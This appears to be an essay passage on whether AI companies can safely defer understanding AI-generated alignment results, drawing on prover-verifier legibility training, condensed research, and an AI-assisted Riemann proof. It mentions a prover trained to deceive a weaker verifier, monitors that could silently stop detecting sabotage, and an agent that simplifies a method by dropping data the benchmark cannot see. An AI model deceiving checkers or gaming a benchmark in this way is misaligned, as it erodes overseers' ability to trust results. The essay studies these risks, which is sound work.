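Much intellectual debt does no harm. People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, and alignment methods may be in use for far less time than drugs. OpenAI changed a great deal between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, including the pretraining data mix, the grading during later training and the techniques for resisting jailbreaks. It also introduced a new set of alignment evaluations. A researcher who spent the summer working out why one of Sol's training methods worked might have finished just as the company stopped using it.

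If failures are independent, easy to see and do little harm, it makes sense to study a method only after it fails. The group in the example would need 20 person-weeks to absorb all 40 methods. If the company used each method through only one change of model generation, about two would fail, and the group could study them in one person-week. A company that rebuilds its methods for every model also avoids much of the risk of applying old methods to new models, because it develops and tests each method on the model it will be applied to.

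This is a strong argument for not trying to absorb everything, but it is weaker when methods depend on the same condition. A company could replace all 40 methods in every generation and still see them all fail at once if the new ones also relied on models being unable to recognise tests. Dung and Mai suggest keeping other alignment methods in reserve for when conditions change, but to choose useful ones, the company has to know what its current methods depend on.

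Tests also tend to outlast the methods they measure. OpenAI uses fixed sets of tasks to compare models and detect backsliding, and it checked Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A test must stay much the same for these comparisons to be meaningful, so a hidden flaw in it can persist through several complete changes of training method. The argument from rapid replacement therefore applies much better to training recipes than to benchmarks and monitors.

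There appears to be no documented case of an AI-made alignment result causing harm after nobody had absorbed it. This is only slightly reassuring because the record is short. Anthropic published its first study of automated alignment researchers only in April 2026, and it trained the released Claude Opus 4.8 with its usual procedure, not with Sonnet 5's solution. A case would also be hard to recognise. Investigators would have to trace a model's fault to a particular result, then show that someone who had absorbed the result would have foreseen the fault. Outsiders have little chance of doing either, because AI companies don't publish which results they have adopted or who has studied them.

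## Whether the debt can be repaid later

If most comprehension debt never causes harm, a company could leave its agents' results unexplained and study only those that turn out to matter, using the better AI it would have by then. James Phoenix makes this argument about software in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, on the site Understanding Data. He has around 350,000 lines of code in use, and says he understands some of it deeply and merely approved the rest. He agrees with Osmani that code now arrives faster than anyone can understand it, but he thinks programmers who respond by trying to understand more won't keep up, because AI keeps getting faster.

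According to Phoenix, what matters most is how long it would take someone to understand a piece of code from scratch when they need to. If it takes minutes, it hardly matters that nobody understands the code today, because the debt creates so little extra work that a team can carry it indefinitely.

He relies on types, tests, logs and the AI itself to keep that time short. Types specify what each part of a program accepts and returns, and they always match the code because the compiler rejects any mismatch. Tests document what the code should do, and logs record what it does in use. The AI that wrote the code can explain it, trace what happens in an unusual case, or say why one approach was better than the alternatives. Phoenix warns that a team can trust these explanations only if it has types, tests and logs to check them against, because otherwise the AI is "guessing fluently".

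The savings could be large in alignment too. The company with 40 unexplained methods would need 20 person-weeks to absorb them all today, at half a week each. Suppose only two ever cause trouble, and by then better AI has cut the time per method to two hours. (These figures are invented.) The company would spend four hours instead of 20 person-weeks, and its researchers could use the time saved on problems that agents can't yet handle.

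If researchers wait, a single explanation may also explain more results. Nearly all the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried against sycophancy used the same published technique, so a good theory of that technique could spare researchers from studying each method separately.

### What deferral depends on

Phoenix was writing about code, and his argument carries over to alignment only under four conditions:

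- The explanation arrives while there is still time to use it.
- It gives the real reason why the result holds.
- People can still follow it.
- The result has an explanation simple enough for a person to grasp.

Whether researchers have time to repay the debt depends on how the problem shows up. A two-hour delay is short if a method has merely stopped improving a score. It is more serious if a chatbot is defending wrong advice about drug doses, because people are taking the wrong doses while the team reads. If a monitor has silently stopped detecting sabotage, nobody knows to ask for an explanation. A slowdown of the kind Amodei proposes would help if researchers spent some of the extra time on old results.

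It is harder to tell whether an explanation gives the real reason. Both explanations of the sycophancy method in the opening case fit its score, and a later AI could offer the wrong one just as fluently as the right one. To check the explanation, the team would still have to use it to predict something new and then test that prediction.

In alignment, unlike in most programming, the company may have trained the explaining model with the same methods that model has to explain. If the sycophancy method taught models to stand by whatever they said first, the explaining model may stand by its first explanation when the team questions it. A model from another company would be a useful second source, although leading models share many of their errors.

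An explanation may be short but hard to follow because it uses concepts that nobody has yet. People might be able to learn those concepts, and better teaching would help. Another explanation may have only easy steps, but a million of them and no shorter route, and better teaching would do little about that.

Phoenix excludes some understanding from his argument. An AI can explain where the boundary between two parts of a program is, but he doesn't trust it to notice that the boundary is in the wrong place. He thinks programmers have to keep that judgement in their own heads, along with knowledge of what the system must never do. The closest equivalent in alignment is probably the choice of measures. A later AI could explain why a method scored 90 on the sycophancy benchmark, but the team might never learn from it that the benchmark was a poor measure of honesty. So a company that defers most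 of its reading still has good reason to study its benchmarks now.

### Writing that weaker readers can check

Companies could make later explanations easier by training models to write clearly. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school math problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

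The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it became harder to fool, and trained the prover against it again.

As training went on, people with little time to check the work judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the training used a small model's judgements and not theirs. They judged the sneaky solutions less accurately, so the same procedure also produced a better deceiver. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be right. The researchers called this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

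Those models are long out of date, but the marks for exposition in First Proof showed that later models have not become clear writers just by getting better at mathematics. Companies that want readable research will probably have to reward it directly and accept some loss elsewhere.

The method is also harder to apply to alignment than to school mathematics. Kirchner, Leike and colleagues knew the right answer to every problem, so they could reward the prover for being right as well as convincing. Nobody has an answer key for a fuzzy task, and a model trained only to convince a weak reader may learn to be persuasive without being right. Crisp tasks are more promising. An agent could be rewarded for a write-up only if a weaker model that had read it correctly predicted how the method it describes would score on new questions.

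Even then, a reader who can confirm each step may not know why the whole method works. This training mainly helps people check results. It would still reduce the debt somewhat, since a clear account would help someone who has to explain the method later understand it sooner.

### Condensing the research and keeping the records

People would also have less to read if agents condensed the research, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. A condensed version would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from it.

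Suppose a company has 300 unread results about sycophancy, and an agent condenses them into three papers. A second agent reads only those papers and predicts, for each of the 300 methods tested, whether it raised the score. It gets 270 right, compared with 180 from general knowledge alone, so the papers corrected 90 of the 120 predictions it would otherwise have got wrong. Subtracting the 180 avoids crediting the papers with what the agent already knew. Training could then reward the first agent for writing papers that increase this gain.

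Bowkis and colleagues see a second benefit for safety assessments. An assessment that draws on three papers instead of 300 has far fewer hidden connections between pieces of evidence to miss.

But the score measures whether the papers predict the conclusions of the original research, and those conclusions may be wrong. If all 300 results depend on a benchmark in which the user is always mistaken, the highest-scoring papers will reproduce the error. They might still help a person catch it, because somebody who reads in one sentence that the best methods all make the model disagree more often may well ask whether that is good, and would be less likely to after skimming 300 separate reports.

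The second agent may also learn from the papers in ways that people can't. The company could check this by giving the three papers to a few researchers and asking them to predict 20 of the conclusions. Their score would measure fairly directly how much they had absorbed. Nobody has published such a test. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing ideas like theirs on finished research that is too recent for the models to have learned about, because the experimenters would already know the right conclusions.

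A team that puts off understanding a result has to keep the evidence it will need later. A final report shows which method did best, but to find out why, somebody usually has to know what did worse, for instance whether the agent had tried the same method without its control examples and seen it fail. Wen and colleagues kept their agents' shared findings and copies of their code outside the workspaces so that the agents couldn't delete them by accident. Reports alone can be a poor substitute for such records. Luo and colleagues found that auditors who had only the manuscript did little better than guess.

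Long logs are less of an obstacle for a team that reads them later, because a future AI can search them. But logs cover only the experiments that were already run. To decide between two explanations, the team may need a new experiment on the old model, which it can't run if the company has deleted the model or the training data. Storing all of this costs money, and a company is unlikely to do it for results it regards as finished.

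### A register of what nobody has explained

Zittrain's balance sheet would record where people had used unexplained answers, so that researchers would know where a theory was most needed. It would also help a company decide which results it can wait to understand.

For an alignment team, the register could be a simple table. The entries below are invented.

| Unexplained item | What relies on it | Person-weeks to absorb | Items that rely on it, per person-week |
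|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | 40 training methods | 1 | 40 |
| Filter that sorts true objections from false ones | 12 sets of training data | 0.5 | 24 |
| Sycophancy training method | 1 chatbot | 0.5 | 2 |
| Method used only on a retired model | Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column gives a rough order of study. The team would start with the benchmark, although it takes the longest, and would skip the retired method. This is the best form of deferral, because the team chooses what to leave unread instead of skipping whatever it has no time for.

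The number of things that rely on an item doesn't measure how much harm its failure would do. Zittrain is happy for people to enjoy an AI's pizza recipe without knowing why peanut butter goes with banana, but he doesn't want them to treat a health prediction as lightly. If the one chatbot in the table gives advice about medicines, its training method should move up the list.

Zittrain also proposed that universities hold copies of otherwise secret data and algorithms once these came into wide enough public use, so that people outside the company could help explain them. AI companies would have an obvious commercial objection and a reasonable safety one, since a published defence against jailbreaks may be easier to defeat.

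The register can list only dependencies that people know about. If all 40 methods also rely on models being unable to recognise a test, and nobody has realised this, the most important entry will be missing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians already have results that are certainly correct and that nobody has fully read. One is a 2016 proof that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be split into two groups without at least one group containing a Pythagorean triple, which is three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c². A computer generated the proof, which takes up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

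Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's developers confirmed the proof the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why people trust such a check. A small program called the kernel performs it using basic rules of logic, and programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

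Alpöge did not fully understand the proof himself. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he knew well. Claude then supplied key steps. In a footnote, Alpöge warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

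They have learned a good deal since. *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, a Croatian report published by srednja.hr in early December, describes the work of a team in Zagreb under the mathematician Siniša Slijepčević. Within 24 hours of the release, at least ten accounts of the basic ideas had appeared, including one from his team, but by his estimate they covered only the outermost 15–20% of the proof. The central idea was the construction of a complicated object called a theta tower, and the team had to work through many layers of machine-written logic to reach it. Several dozen AI agents worked on this for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them on track.

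Alpöge expected somebody to simplify the proof massively, and "likely immediately", according to the announcement reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Several other versions now exist, and most appear in Root.cz's Czech report, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

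| Version of the proof | Length | What a reader can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean code | 17.4 million lines | A computer has checked every step |
| Lean code written to be readable | About 300,000 lines | A computer has checked every step |
| Compact Lean code | About 76,000 lines | A computer has checked every step |
| Exposition by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages | Largely AI-written, with no full independent human review |
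| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages | Largely AI-written, with no full independent human review |
| Draft by Michael Rubinstein, 22 November | 265 pages | Several intermediate results still lacked a readable proof |

(Some early reports gave a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later said that this figure was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).)

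Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, has also outlined the basic argument in 15 steps. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These requirements conflict because, for example, a positive whole number divisible by a million can't be less than a million. Specialists can follow an outline like this and say what each part is for, even if they haven't checked the details.

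Slijepčević says mathematicians now understand the key elements well. A professional could read and check the entire proof, but he thinks this would probably take several years. So about two weeks after the release, people could explain the main ideas, but nobody could have worked through the whole argument without a computer. The mathematicians who wrote or commissioned the long expositions had to rely on AI for much of the text.

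This is good evidence for Phoenix's view. AI helped to shorten the proof, translate it and find its main ideas far faster than people could have managed alone. Through the translation, Slijepčević's team also recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps, although the code mentioned neither of them.

It is also a favourable case, because the proof attracted leading mathematicians and several groups with a lot of computing power, all of whom badly wanted to understand it. A training method that came 14th on a leaderboard would not get that attention.

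### A proof without an explanation

Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof he couldn't explain. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous". Hindustan Times reports that Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended him. Calegari teaches his students that the goal is understanding, but he regards the proof as something Alpöge found and passed on for others to study, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin."

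Calegari's position is close to deferral, which is easier to defend in mathematics because an unread proof does no damage. Mathematicians do lose the understanding they had hoped to gain. Hardly anybody doubted the hypothesis, but James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that people had really wanted to know why it was true. In an interview eight months before the proof, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao said mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect the solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After the proof appeared, he stressed that people will need time to absorb it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*.

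In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that a person who proves a hard theorem normally has to invent concepts that make the problem manageable. Universities could therefore reward theorems and get the concepts as well. AI can now produce a theorem without producing a concept that anyone else can use, so universities that keep rewarding theorems may get less understanding in return.

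Bessis also gives an example of a debt that nobody repaid. After leaving academia to found a startup, he thought of a result he considers his best. He put it at the bottom of a slide for his last invited talk without writing out the proof, hoping a younger mathematician would take it up. He later realised that by claiming the result he had already taken the credit, which left nobody else a reason to do the work.

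Alignment researchers could easily be in the same position. Once a company has adopted a method, whoever explains it will get less credit than whoever finds the next one. Researchers could use a register of unexplained results to find what needs explaining, but they would still get less credit for that work. A company that plans to understand its results later may need to start assigning people to do so now.

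Understanding doesn't guarantee that a proof is right, either. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of more than 10,000 pages. Mathematicians regarded it as complete in the early 1980s, but the part on quasithin groups had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

This fits Bessis's observation that published mathematics is full of bugs but people can nearly always repair them. Whoever wrote the proof understood the idea behind it, so a faulty step tends to be a slip in an argument whose overall approach is right. Similarly, a team that has absorbed an alignment result can often mend the method when part of it fails, while a team that has only a score may have to start again.

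The classification also gives reason to doubt that every result has a simple explanation, since its proof is still enormous after generations of work. Slijepčević believes that the Riemann hypothesis has a short, elegant proof, and Alpöge thinks most of his argument will turn out to be unnecessary. They may well be right, but nobody has found such a proof, and one may not exist.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

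The Riemann proof at least partly uses mathematics that people already had. Chess provides some evidence on whether people can learn ideas that only an AI has. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of its ideas and teach them to four grandmasters.

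They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the line of play it preferred from weaker ones. They kept a pattern only if it was unusual in human play and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions. Bowkis and colleagues would score condensed research in much the same way as the second test, using one AI to show whether another can learn from it.

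The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same ideas, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions, and all four did better than they had at the start.

The experiment had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded the ideas that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could pick up. Still, the players learned to choose good moves in positions they had never seen, which is closer to absorbing an idea than repeating someone's account of it is.

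Alignment researchers could try something similar by studying conversations in which the sycophancy method had worked or failed, then predicting what the chatbot would do in new ones. If their predictions improved, they would have repaid part of the debt, even if they couldn't yet put their reasons into words. But the grandmasters had spent most of their lives on chess, and a researcher who had handed over most experiments to agents might have much less experience to build on.

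### Why alignment is harder to defer

A person who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis doesn't need to read its proof. Somebody has to confirm that the few lines stating the theorem express the hypothesis, and the kernel checks the proof. Other mathematicians can then safely build on it. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. An independent check the next day found and listed three outside theorems that the new code assumed, so other people knew exactly what they still had to verify.

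No such list exists for the claim that a training method makes a chatbot more honest. Researchers have no agreed formal statement of honesty that a computer could check, and an experiment can depend on assumptions that nobody has written down. A benchmark is the nearest thing to a kernel, but it shows only that the model gave certain answers to certain questions. A checked proof stays correct even if nobody reads it for ten years, but an unread alignment result can be wrong the whole time a company relies on it.

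The lack of a checker also makes it riskier to simplify a result. Whenever Sernau's team removed something from the Riemann proof, a computer could confirm that the rest still proved the theorem. Suppose an agent tries to simplify the sycophancy method by removing one ingredient at a time and keeping each change if the score stays at 90. In some of the two thousand training conversations, the user is right and the model should give way. The benchmark contains no such users, so the agent can delete those conversations without lowering the score, even though deleting them makes the chatbot more likely to contradict people who are right.

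A shorter version isn't necessarily clearer, even if it is correct. Sernau's team published separate compact and readable versions, and the readable one is about four times as long. According to Techno-Science, the shortened code is also still very different from an argument written for people. An alignment team that asked its agents for the smallest working version of a method would learn which parts weren't needed on the benchmark, but it would still have to find out why the remaining parts worked.

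An AI company may have replaced its model by the time somebody explains an old method, whereas the prime numbers will be the same when somebody finds a better proof. Benchmarks and monitors last longer, so a late explanation of those is more likely to be useful. Even so, the company would need the explanation before relying on them to decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe, because a later explanation could not undo the decision.
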